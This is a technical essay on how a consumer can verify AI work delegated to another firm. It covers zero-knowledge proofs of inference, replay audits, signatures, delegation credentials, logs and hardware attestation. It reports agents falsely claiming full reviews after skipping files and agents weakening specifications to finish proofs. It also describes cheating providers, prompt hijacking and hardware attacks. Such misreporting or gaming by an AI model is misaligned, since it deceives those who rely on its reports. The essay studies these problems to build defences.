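*Inference* means running a trained model to get an answer. A customer that pays for a particular model can't easily tell whether that model produced the answer, and the quality of the answer is an unreliable clue. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that a routing service may secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker may tamper with the text on its way to the user.

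In the usual scheme, the provider publishes the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) and a commitment to its weights. The customer sends a prompt, and the provider returns an answer with a proof. The proof shows that running the published architecture with the committed weights on that prompt produces that answer.

Sumcheck handles the matrix products, but a model also uses functions that are not made of sums and products, such as exponentials. Proof systems handle these with *lookup tables*. The provider commits to a table of the function's inputs and outputs, then proves that every pair it used appears in the table. Using a table makes the arithmetic slightly less precise. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) found that tables with 65,536 entries changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. Proof systems also generally replace a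 model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers or fixed decimal places. The proof applies to this adapted model, so the provider has to serve that version to its customers.

Wang's system proves each layer of a model separately. Every proof includes fingerprints of the layer's input and output, and the consumer checks that the output of one layer matches the input of the next. Different machines can generate the proofs in parallel. A consumer short of time could check only the most sensitive layers, but if the provider guessed which layers those were, it could cheat in the others. The system hides the weights from the consumer, but the provider still reads the prompt, as with any ordinary AI service. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, compared with 768 for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and estimated the rest.

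Other systems can handle much larger models. Xia and colleagues list one that proves a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and newer ones that prove a whole generated text at once instead of starting a new proof for each word. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times, so for now it is impractical to use on every request.

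Verifiable computation authenticates one run of a fixed program, but an agent takes many steps and combines models, tools and sometimes people (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, *VET Your Agent*, 2025). *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by covering an agent's whole transcript with a single proof, and it demonstrates the method on a real coding-assistant session.

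Even so, whoever runs the agent can choose which outputs to pass on. If the contractor runs a model ten times and forwards the forecast it likes best, the proof for that run is still valid. The two firms can prevent this by fixing beforehand the prompt and the *seed* that determines the model's random choices, so that only one output counts as the answer.

### Running the model again

An auditor can instead rerun a sample of the answers, which takes much less computation than generating a cryptographic proof. Suppose an independent auditor has the weights and the prompts, and reruns 1% of a provider's answers, chosen at random after delivery. If the provider cheats on 300 answers, the chance that the auditor misses all of them is only about 5%. The auditor does about 1% as much computation as the provider.

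Checking a computation by rerunning it works only if the model gives the same output both times, and often it doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order its software sets for speed. A tiny difference in the result can change which word the model picks, and the two texts diverge from there.

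Auditors have tended to accept approximate matches, and a dishonest provider can exploit this tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists three ways to do so: hiding messages in the outputs, changing the software without reporting it, and secretly running extra work on the same machine.

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that most of the apparent randomness isn't random. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when they used the same chip model, software versions, number format, way of dividing the work among chips, and *batch size*, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Two A100 chips from different cloud companies gave identical results. The number of other requests in a batch could change an answer's rounding errors, but their content never did. The other settings rarely change while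 a service is running, so the provider only has to record one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model.

Cankaya did find some true randomness in routines where parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. This affected only some models with weights compressed to integers, and using a different routine removed it in the model Cankaya examined.

An auditor doesn't necessarily need the same hardware either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip, including a full pass through a small language model, Qwen 3 4B. Exact predictions let the auditor use rounding errors as evidence, because if the provider secretly used different software or processed extra requests, the last digits of its results will often differ from the emulator's.

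Replay requires someone outside the provider to have the weights and the prompts. That is fine for openly available models, but for a proprietary one, the provider and its customers would have to agree on an auditor they all trust. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets any customer check an answer without seeing the weights. Replay also catches cheating only with some probability, so it works best against a provider that would lose a lot if caught.

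### What a valid proof leaves open

Many of the agents studied by Smyth and colleagues claimed a full review after skipping files. A provider could attach a valid proof of inference to every one of those false claims, because the model did write them. A proof can also establish that a named model produced the summary of supplier reviews from the agreed prompt and the complete set of reviews. This rules out the use of a cheaper model and later edits by the contractor, but the summary may still favour one supplier. Similarly, if the forecast program contains a mistake, it will produce a wrong number with a valid proof.

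A valid proof may not show that a capable model did the work. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) examines the case where the architecture is public but the weights are private. The commitment stops the provider from changing the weights later, but the paper shows that the provider can initially choose weights that make a large declared model behave exactly like a much smaller one. The provider can then run the small model, charge for the large one, and still prove every answer.

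In the test, the declared model had 12 layers and a width of 1,024, but the model that did the work had 6 layers and a width of 512. The outputs and the time taken to produce them matched the small model's. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 to 3.1 times as long. But generating the proofs took about as much computation as it did for the honest large model, so the provider gains most from the fraud when it proves only the few answers that an auditor asks about.

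Everything the proof system proves here is true, but it is a mistake to read a proof about weights as evidence of effort. Gong and colleagues found this mistake in public descriptions by Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, and CoinGecko, which publishes market data.

They found no complete remedy for private weights. The provider could prove that its weights are not all zero, but other models that do no useful work would still pass that test. Surprise tests with difficult prompts make cheating riskier without ruling it out. Specialised hardware could monitor what runs, but the customer would have to trust the manufacturer. The problem doesn't arise in the same form with public weights, because the customer can compute the fingerprint from the published weights and compare it with the provider's.

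For most purposes the wholesaler should care only about how well the model performs, not its size. An independent evaluator could test the model behind a given fingerprint and publish the score. A hollow model would score only as well as the small model inside it. Each later proof would then tie an answer to the model that was tested. The provider might be able to keep the weights private during the test, since Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor.

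## Signed records, attested hardware and facts from outside

A proof that the contractor ran the forecast program is still valid if a clerk entered half the sales figures wrong. Like those figures, much of what a consumer wants to know about delegated work cannot be calculated, including whether a manager approved an order, whether an agent had permission to place it, and what the stock database showed at noon. A proof can only take these facts as inputs, and the consumer has to get them from someone who observed them.

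That is the best argument for accountability over proof. Firms have long traded on invoices, receipts and signatures, which identify who must answer for the goods but don't prove their quality. Accountability also takes little effort, and it works for jobs that have no formal specification, such as the summary of supplier reviews. If the contractor signs the summary and the wholesaler later finds that it left out every complaint about one supplier, the contractor can't deny having written it.

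Ciliberto and colleagues pointed out, when discussing ordinary contracts, that an AI agent may not care whether anyone blames it. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, argues that an agent can never be the responsible party anyway, because it may exist for only a few seconds and its owner can start an identical one. The report compares this to being hit from behind by a car, when you don't care about the car's serial number. The record has to lead to whoever gave the agent its task, or perhaps to the company that supplied the model.

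One weakness of accountability is that it takes effect after the harm. Someone must notice the fault, and the firm at fault must still exist and be able to pay.

### What a signature establishes

A digital signature uses two linked numbers: a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, works through the mathematics of one common method, Schnorr's, with very small numbers. All the powers below are remainders after division by 23. The contractor's private key is 7, and its public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. To sign a message, the contractor:

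1. picks a random number, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8
2. hashes the 8 together with the message to get a challenge, say 5
3. computes 3 + 5 · 7 = 38 and keeps the remainder after division by 11, which is 5 (11 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here)

The signature is the pair 8 and 5. The wholesaler recomputes the challenge from the message and checks that 2⁵ and 8 · 13⁵ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 9, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the message and the challenge becomes 6, the second number becomes 8 · 13⁶, which leaves 2, and the check fails. Real keys are so long that working out the private key from the public one should be impractical.

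A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show that the message is true or that anyone received it. To identify the signer, the wholesaler also needs a reliable list of which key belongs to which firm. Even then, anyone who steals a key can sign as its owner. AI agents may make theft more likely, since Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language model can keep a private key secret from someone who writes a clever prompt. It is safer to keep the key in separate software that the agent can't read.

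### Permission to act

A signature on an order doesn't show that the signer was allowed to place it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes credentials that let an outsider verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted these actions. In one example, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a patient's claim. Without credentials, an impostor could submit claims in the hospital's name, or the insurer could reject genuine claims because it wasn't sure who had sent them.

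South and colleagues' design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let a calendar app read someone's calendar. A credential can also state what an agent cannot do. They imagine a text-only agent that makes a diagnosis without watching a specialist's video, and a doctor who overlooks the standard caveat at the end of the diagnosis. If the credential had listed the limitation, the medical portal could have requested that a human review the video.

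Bucci and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. If you lend a friend your secret code for a nightclub, your friend can impersonate you. The club can't tell the two of you apart, and you can't cancel your friend's access without changing your own code. With delegation, the owner can revoke each permission separately, and every use can be traced to the person who received that permission.

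The consumer still depends on the credential's issuer and on current information about which credentials the issuer has revoked. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, limit the damage from a stolen credential by issuing permissions that cover a single task and expire when it ends. No credential guarantees that an agent will use its permission sensibly. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, an agent that may move money to pay your bills could also put the money into a risky investment.

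### Logs and receipts

A signed record is of little use if one side can delete it or write it after the event. Append-only logs make it hard to do either unnoticed. Suppose a log has four entries. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then combines the two resulting hashes into a single hash called the root. It then signs a *checkpoint* containing the root, the number of entries and the time. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. Anyone can recompute the root from entry 3 and these two values. For a log with a million entries, the operator would need to supply only about 20 values. Changing any entry changes the root, so it no longer matches the checkpoint.

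The operator could still show each side a different version of the log. A *witness*, ideally an independent organisation, makes this harder by signing the checkpoints it has seen. An *extension proof* shows that a later checkpoint contains everything in an earlier one. The consumer then has to trust that the operator and the witness aren't working together.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) combines a credential with a log. Before an agent may act, its user signs a receipt that contains the permitted actions, the prohibitions that no later instruction can override, a time window, and a hash of the instructions the agent's operator plans to give it. The receipt goes into the log, whose timestamp is the official one, so nobody can backdate the permission.

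The hash covers only the instructions that the operator declared, so it can't show whether the operator secretly gave the agent different ones. Nelson, whose company Authproof offers a hosted version of the system, therefore goes too far in writing that the public log makes any deviation from those instructions provable. Catching a secret substitution requires establishing what the agent actually ran, and Nelson's draft includes an optional hardware measurement to do this.

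### Evidence bundles for later disputes

Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, collect records like these into one bundle per message, so that an outsider can judge a dispute later without access to either firm's systems. In their example, a doctor's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, the laboratory's agent returns the result, and an agent submits a claim to the insurer. Each piece of evidence in the bundle supports a limited claim:

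| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | The sender wrote this message | Whether the message reached the log or the receiver |
| Log entry and signed checkpoint | The log contained the message | Whether the receiver got it |
| Witness's signature | The witness endorsed this checkpoint | Whether the operator showed others a different log |
| Extension proof | The later log keeps everything in the earlier one | Whether the operator and witness colluded |
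| Checkpoint history | This checkpoint appears in an intact journal | Whether the receiver got the message |
| Chain of permissions | The sender had authority to act | Whether anyone finished the work |
| Receiver's signed receipt | The receiver confirmed that it had admitted the message for processing | Whether it then did anything |

Every bundle must pass five basic checks: its format, the message's hash, the sender's signature, the message's place in the log, and the checkpoint's signature. A policy can require more. The verifier accepts a bundle if it passes every check that the policy requires, and acceptance supports a particular claim only if

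checks the claim needs ⊆ checks the policy requires.

Verifying that a message entered the log requires the five basic checks, and verifying that the receiver admitted it also requires a sixth, on a receipt that the receiver signed. If the policy didn't require a receipt, passing the checks is no evidence that the receiver admitted the message, even if the network reported a successful delivery.

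Whoever picks the policy therefore has a lot of influence. A bundle that passes a strict policy will also pass a looser one, but acceptance under the looser one means less. Alshammari and Bahsi assume that the firms agreed on a policy beforehand and recorded it, but their verifier doesn't check that the reviewer is using the agreed one.

A prototype was tested on 1,200 bundles from 300 invented medical cases. Checking an insurance claim took a median of 930 milliseconds, or 352 milliseconds if the policy didn't require the checkpoint history. The history is slow to check because the prototype reads all 1,200 records in it twice and verifies two signatures in each. The bundles are small, with median sizes between about 4.6 and 6.9 kilobytes depending on the type of message.

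An early version of the verifier rejected all 17 bundles with damaged, mismatched or missing evidence. It checked that an MRI result was genuine and came from the right case and examination, but not that it was the result the insurance claim cited. When Alshammari and Bahsi substituted another genuine result from the same examination, the verifier accepted it in all 50 tests. They then made the claim's signature cover the cited result's hash, its sender's key and its exact place in the log. The corrected verifier rejected all 200 wrong references. Any scheme that collects separately valid pieces of evidence can have this flaw, and checking each piece more carefully won't find it.

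The method gives no protection if someone steals a signing key or if everyone who produced the evidence colludes. In the prototype, the log and the witness have different keys but run in the same process, so the witness isn't yet an independent check.

### Attested hardware

A signature can identify a firm, but it doesn't show which software produced the record. Hardware attestation can show this. Some Intel and AMD processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, which encrypts the program's memory and is meant to keep out even someone with full control of the rest of the machine. The hardware records a hash of the software it loads, called the *measurement*. It then uses a key traceable to the manufacturer to sign a report containing the measurement and a short piece of data from the program. A consumer who knows the right measurement can check the report from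 anywhere. The Airlock in proof-carrying contracts relies on such reports.

Attestation can cover almost any program and avoids the heavy computation of a cryptographic proof, but the consumer must trust the manufacturer and the hardware's defences. Like a proof that a program ran, it does not detect bugs or false inputs.

### An order under the limit

Gopalakrishna mainly describes a system that combines attestation with zero-knowledge proofs. In one example, before a trading agent places a client's order, a risk agent must confirm that the order is within the client's $10 million limit. Today the trading agent either sends the amount or asserts that it has checked. Sending the amount reveals more than the risk agent needs to know, and EU law treats the amount as the client's personal data, which firms must process no more than they need to. If the trading agent only asserts that it has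 checked, an attacker who has taken it over with a malicious prompt can make it assert anything.

In Gopalakrishna's system, the trading agent sends a proof to a gateway, a small program that contains no language model. Suppose the order is for $7.35 million. Software next to the data commits to the amount v by computing

C = v·G + r·H,

where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that hides v. One commitment can be subtracted from another, so the gateway can compute limit·G − C by itself. The result is a commitment to the limit minus v, here $2.65 million, although the gateway learns neither amount. The software then proves that both hidden numbers lie between 0 and 2³² cents, or about $43 million.

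For an order of $12.5 million, the limit minus v is −$2.5 million. The curve's arithmetic uses remainders, which turn this negative number into a positive one far outside the permitted range, so the trading agent can't produce a valid proof.

A governance team sets and signs the limits, because otherwise a hijacked agent could register a much higher limit and comply with it. Each proof also covers the order's reference number, the identities of the two agents and a one-time number from the gateway, so an agent can't reuse the proof for another order.

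On a single virtual processor, a 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check. In the detailed benchmarks, these figures are for a proof about one range, but the limit needs two, so the whole check may take up to twice as long. That is still within the 10 to 50 milliseconds that Gopalakrishna allows for a live tool call.

The system behaved as intended in all eleven adversarial experiments, which included altered proofs, reused proofs and unsigned limits. In one, 2,000 random forgery attempts all failed. Gopalakrishna rightly calls this a sanity check, because the security comes from the established cryptography behind the proofs.

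Like the Airlock, the system must be the agent's only route to the market. It hides only the amounts, so a burst of limit checks would still reveal that someone is trading heavily. Gopalakrishna designed it mainly for departments of one company that shouldn't see each other's data. The same proofs would work between companies, but the companies would also have to agree on legal terms and how to identify each other, and they would need a gateway they both trust.

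### The number in the proof and the number on record

The proof applies only to the number in the commitment. If the order system records $12.5 million and the trading agent commits to $7.35 million, the proof is still valid. It does not guarantee *source integrity*, the match between the value in the proof and the value in the system of record. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the resources the proofs require.

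The simplest remedy is to run the proving software beside the order system and have that system sign the commitment, so the agent never handles the amount. This requires the cooperation of whoever owns the order system. For a consumer that needs to know which program read the amount, Gopalakrishna joins the proof to a hardware attestation. The proving software runs in a TEE, reads the amount and commits to it. The two pieces of evidence then refer to each other:

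- The hardware's report includes a hash of the commitment, the limit's identifier and version, the order reference and the one-time number. Nobody can pass the report off as evidence for another commitment.
- The challenges in the proof depend on a hash of the report. Nobody can move the proof to another report.

If the report and the proof were sent together without being linked, an attacker could replace one and keep the other. They also share a one-time number, so nobody can pair a fresh report with an old proof. The governance team signs the measurement of the permitted program as well, so a hijacked agent can't substitute its own program.

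Gopalakrishna tested this design with a mock attestation authority whose secret key anyone can work out. The tests show that the steps fit together and that the gateway rejects mismatched pieces, but they don't show that the design is secure on real hardware. They also revealed that in an early version, every honest proof failed if the governance team hadn't registered a measurement. The prover always included an attestation, but the gateway took it into account only when a measurement was registered. On real hardware, the attestation would add several kilobytes to a 608-byte proof, and every new build of the proving software would need a new measurement registered.

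Even then, the evidence would establish which program made the commitment, but not what data it was given. An enclave on Amazon's cloud, for instance, has no network connection of its own, so its data arrives through a host machine that may be hostile. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection that runs from the order system and ends inside the protected program. The measured code would include what the program needs to recognise the order system. The paper specifies this connection but doesn't implement it. With it, the consumer would have good evidence of what the order system recorded, but the record itself could still be wrong if, for example, a clerk had entered the wrong amount.

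### No standard field for a proof

In August 2026, according to Gopalakrishna, none of the mainstream agent protocols had a field for evidence about the data. The Model Context Protocol leaves authorisation to OAuth-style logins, and A2A's agent cards cover only identity and authentication.

Gopalakrishna proposes a standard attachment and made it work in both protocols, as a tool-call parameter in one and as part of a message in the other. The protocols can evidently carry a proof already, but they lack a shared rule about where the proof goes, what it means and when to refuse a request that comes without one. Two firms could agree on such a rule privately, but a third firm wouldn't know about it. For now the attachment is one researcher's proposal, so a consumer can't expect unfamiliar agents to support it.

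### Attacks on the hardware

Anyone who relies on attestation must take several successful attacks into account. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They built it for less than $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, and used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, they could sign a valid report for unprotected software. KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM that needs a device costing less than 50 euros. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made servers read out-of-date memory as if it were current, which let them forge attestation reports on one Intel system.

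The manufacturers reply that they never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel calls such attacks "out of scope" in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, for the same reason, says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), on Bruce Schneier's blog, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these environments are supposed to withstand.

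How much the attacks matter depends on whom the consumer wants protection from. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that attackers have to install a device in the machine itself, which is much harder in a guarded data centre. This helps against strangers but not against the firm that owns the server, and many users chose this hardware so that they wouldn't have to trust that firm.

Guards don't stop attacks that need only software, either. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a research project on AMD's chips, describes an attack that lets a malicious cloud operator change a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract a root secret from an older AMD processor.

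The way some services use attestation also has a weakness. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an internet connection. With all seven, an attacker could get the client to verify a genuine server and then send its data to a compromised one.

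ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, seems right to consider the technology a useful extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator.

Users have responded mainly by asking where the machine is. An ordinary attestation doesn't show who has custody of a machine, so a report from an attacker's garage can look just like one from a data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* examines how blockchain networks reacted to the attacks of 2025. Its author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this hardware. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so.

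Intel has specified a way for a data centre's owner to sign for particular processors, though the tools weren't available when the post appeared. A project called Proof of Cloud has people verify in person that a provider controls a given machine. Both remedies add another signed statement by someone the consumer has to trust.

For the wholesaler, this makes an attestation from a server in the contractor's own office only a little better than the contractor's signature, at least when the contractor would gain a lot from forging it. A report from a large cloud company's data centre is much better evidence, because the contractor can't easily get at the machine and the cloud company has no interest in the forecast. Breaking the hardware doesn't break a zero-knowledge proof. In Gopalakrishna's system, a forged attestation would remove the assurance that the committed amount came from the order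 system, but the amount would still have to be under the limit.

The wholesaler could also have two unrelated operators run the same job and compare the results, since one honest operator is enough to expose a false answer. But both operators would then hold the sales data, and either could leak it.

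## Whether a formal statement can carry what the consumer meant

Even if the wholesaler trusts the contractor's hardware, signatures and proofs, it may get the wrong work. A proof shows that the work meets a formal specification, but the wholesaler wanted correct invoices, a useful forecast and a fair summary. Someone has to translate those wishes into formal statements, and a checker can't verify the translation because it receives only the formal statements.

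### The case against verified programs

The classic attack on proving programs correct is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). It argues that mathematicians rarely come to believe a theorem by checking a long chain of formal steps. They explain the proof to colleagues, look for holes, simplify it and use it in other work. This exposes errors, though sometimes slowly; Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. A formal proof about a program gets none of this attention because it is too long and dull for anyone to want to read. De Millo and colleagues conclude that people can only take it on faith.

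This part of the argument is less convincing now. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) repeat Maurer's point from thirty years earlier that people trust compilers, even though nobody reads the machine code they produce either. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever approve a real-life program, but researchers have since verified the CompCert compiler and seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C.

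Two of their other objections matter more to someone who receives delegated work. One is that people start with an informal requirement and end with a formal program, and no proof can cover the step from one to the other. In an answer quoted by Asperti and colleagues, Maurer describes the situation well but concedes the objection. Maurer says that a proof of correctness has a formal step, which shows that the program meets the specification, and an informal step, which shows that the specification meets the user's expectations, and that neither is valid without the other.

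The other objection is that a proof has value only if the program and the specification have independent origins. When a program fails its specification, programmers adjust whichever is easier to change, and after enough rounds the two agree because programmers made them agree. AI agents make this worse, since one agent can write the program, the specification and the proof in an afternoon. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement rather than find the bug. A handoff between organisations can help, because if the wholesaler finalises the specification before the contractor starts, the contractor can adjust only the program.

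The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but a program running on a machine is a causal process, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical process will do. Ladkin refutes this in a few lines in *Fetzer* (2019). If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it and the proof takes one step, so verification can't be impossible. The refutation works, but only with a specification that requires nothing, which somewhat supports the sceptics' other complaint.

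*Editorial Process Verification*, a published letter, gives a better reply. It objects that Fetzer wrongly took the purpose of verification to be an absolute guarantee. A proof supports only the conditional claim that the program behaves as specified if the processor carries out its instructions as described. Fetzer was right that nobody can prove the processor will do so. That assumption belongs to the trusted base, along with the checker.

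In his *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport writes that the 1979 paper makes excellent observations but draws the wrong conclusions. His main complaint is that it offered a choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted. Some of today's sceptics are more moderate. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but regards doing so as close to an appeal to authority and an unsatisfying substitute for human scepticism. A mathematician wants to understand why a theorem is true. The wholesaler doesn't need to know why its invoices are right, but it does need to know what "right" means in the specification.

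Sceptics now also cite a theorem about programs, the difficulty of translating ordinary language into formal statements, and the lack of agreed definitions for things like fairness. People often treat these three arguments as one, though they lead to quite different conclusions.

### Deciding for every program, proving for one

Rice's theorem concerns behavioural properties that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. (Textbooks call these properties "semantic", although they have nothing to do with what an output means to people.)

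The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program would ever email out the customer list. For any program P, we could switch off P's email and write a new program that runs P and then emails the list. The new program sends the list exactly when P finishes, so the procedure could decide whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

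The contractor may still be able to certify that its program keeps the list private, because Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, and the contractor needs a proof about just one. For the loop over four items, the proof was three lines of arithmetic. The wholesaler's checker only checks the proof it received rather than deciding the property itself, and checking a proof always finishes.

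The contractor can also choose which program to deliver, so if a clever program is hard to prove correct, it can often deliver a simpler one instead. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote programs along with proofs that the programs met formal specifications, and the models were free to change a program to make its proof easier.

Rice's theorem implies that some safe programs can't be proved safe. Suppose the rules of proof let the contractor prove, for every program, either that it sends out the list or that it never does. The wholesaler could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one or the other. This search would settle the question for every program, which the theorem shows is impossible. So some programs have neither proof. These must all be safe, because if one sent the list, a record of its run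 up to that moment would prove it. A consumer that insists on certificates will therefore turn away some good work, and shouldn't treat a missing certificate as evidence of a fault.

For any verifier that never makes a false claim but may decline to answer, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, construct a program that always finishes, although the verifier can't confirm this. The simplest version runs the verifier on the claim that the program itself always finishes. If the verifier approves the claim, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. Approval would make the claim false, so the verifier can't approve it, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts the verifier can follow this reasoning and know that the program finishes.

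The result is correct, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it from halting to a general class of program properties. It has little bearing on ordinary deliveries, though, because nobody would order this program. The person's advantage also depends on the added assumption that the verifier is accurate. A second verifier with this assumption among its rules could also approve the program, but would have a blind spot of its own.

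### Can a translation be faithful?

Turning a requirement into a specification used to be slow work for experts. Language models now do much of it, and their translation of mathematical prose into a language such as Lean is called *autoformalisation*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem in a standard hierarchy.

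Their example is an imaginary textbook with an infinite list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one polynomial p on the list, the textbook's author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r may not exist. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate. A careless translator could define n with Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, which returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, although the textbook's definition gives r no value here, and Lean accepts the theorem because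 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

They rank problems by the number of *limits* needed to solve them, and use this ranking to state how hard it is to know when to refuse. Deciding whether a program finishes takes one limit. A machine outputs "no", runs the program, and changes its output to "yes" if the program stops. The output changes at most once and ends up right, though an observer may never know that it is final. A problem that needs two limits takes a sequence of such processes, whose final outputs eventually stop changing from one process to the next.

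Bastounis and colleagues prove that if the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n, deciding whether the smallest n exists takes two limits, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail. They then build harder definitions by alternating more phrases of the form "there is a number such that" and "for every number", and show that each level of the hierarchy contains a problem of this kind. A translator that either faithfully translated or correctly refused every one of these definitions would have to solve problems beyond every level.

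The theorem holds, but it shows less about translation than this suggests, because it assumes a translator that must always give one of those two answers. It doesn't apply to a translator that can reply "I can't tell whether this number exists", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator will often have to say it doesn't know. In a contract, that reply would be helpful, because the consumer could ask the author.

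The difficulty also comes from the polynomials, so a human expert would face it too. The translator could keep the doubt in the formal text by stating the existence of n as a separate claim for the author to prove, without needing to know whether it is true. Bastounis and colleagues use a stricter idea of faithfulness, under which a text about a number that doesn't exist has no faithful translation. The version with an explicit unproved claim seems more useful to a consumer because it shows exactly what still needs proof.

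Default values are a more practical worry than the hierarchy. In Lean, ordinary division by 0 gives 0, so a specification that limits the average discount per item holds automatically for an order with no items. The wholesaler may have meant that such orders should never get an invoice.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Bastounis and colleagues also examined OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published the proof as a paper and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the formal theorem is correctly proved, but they dispute whether the Lean proof matches the paper.

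One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest statement in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, a bound on the effect of pressure depends on one quantity in the paper and on two in Lean, because the two proofs use different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean has checked a different argument from the paper's, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

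They trace the mismatch to the test for success. If any valid Lean proof of the theorem counts, an AI asked to translate a mistaken argument does best by finding a correct one. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original proof was fine.

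How much this matters depends on what the consumer ordered. If it ordered only the theorem, it has what it ordered. If it plans to build on the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives, the Lean code gives it no assurance about that lemma. The wholesaler could have a similar problem if the contractor explains in prose why a program is correct but proves it in a different way. The program is safe to run, but a programmer who later relies on the explanation to change the program may break it.

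For consumers who want the argument as well, *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) presents a method that matches each step of Euclid's prose proofs with formal steps. The paper aims to be more faithful than earlier work but does not claim perfect faithfulness.

### Formal statements that miss the point

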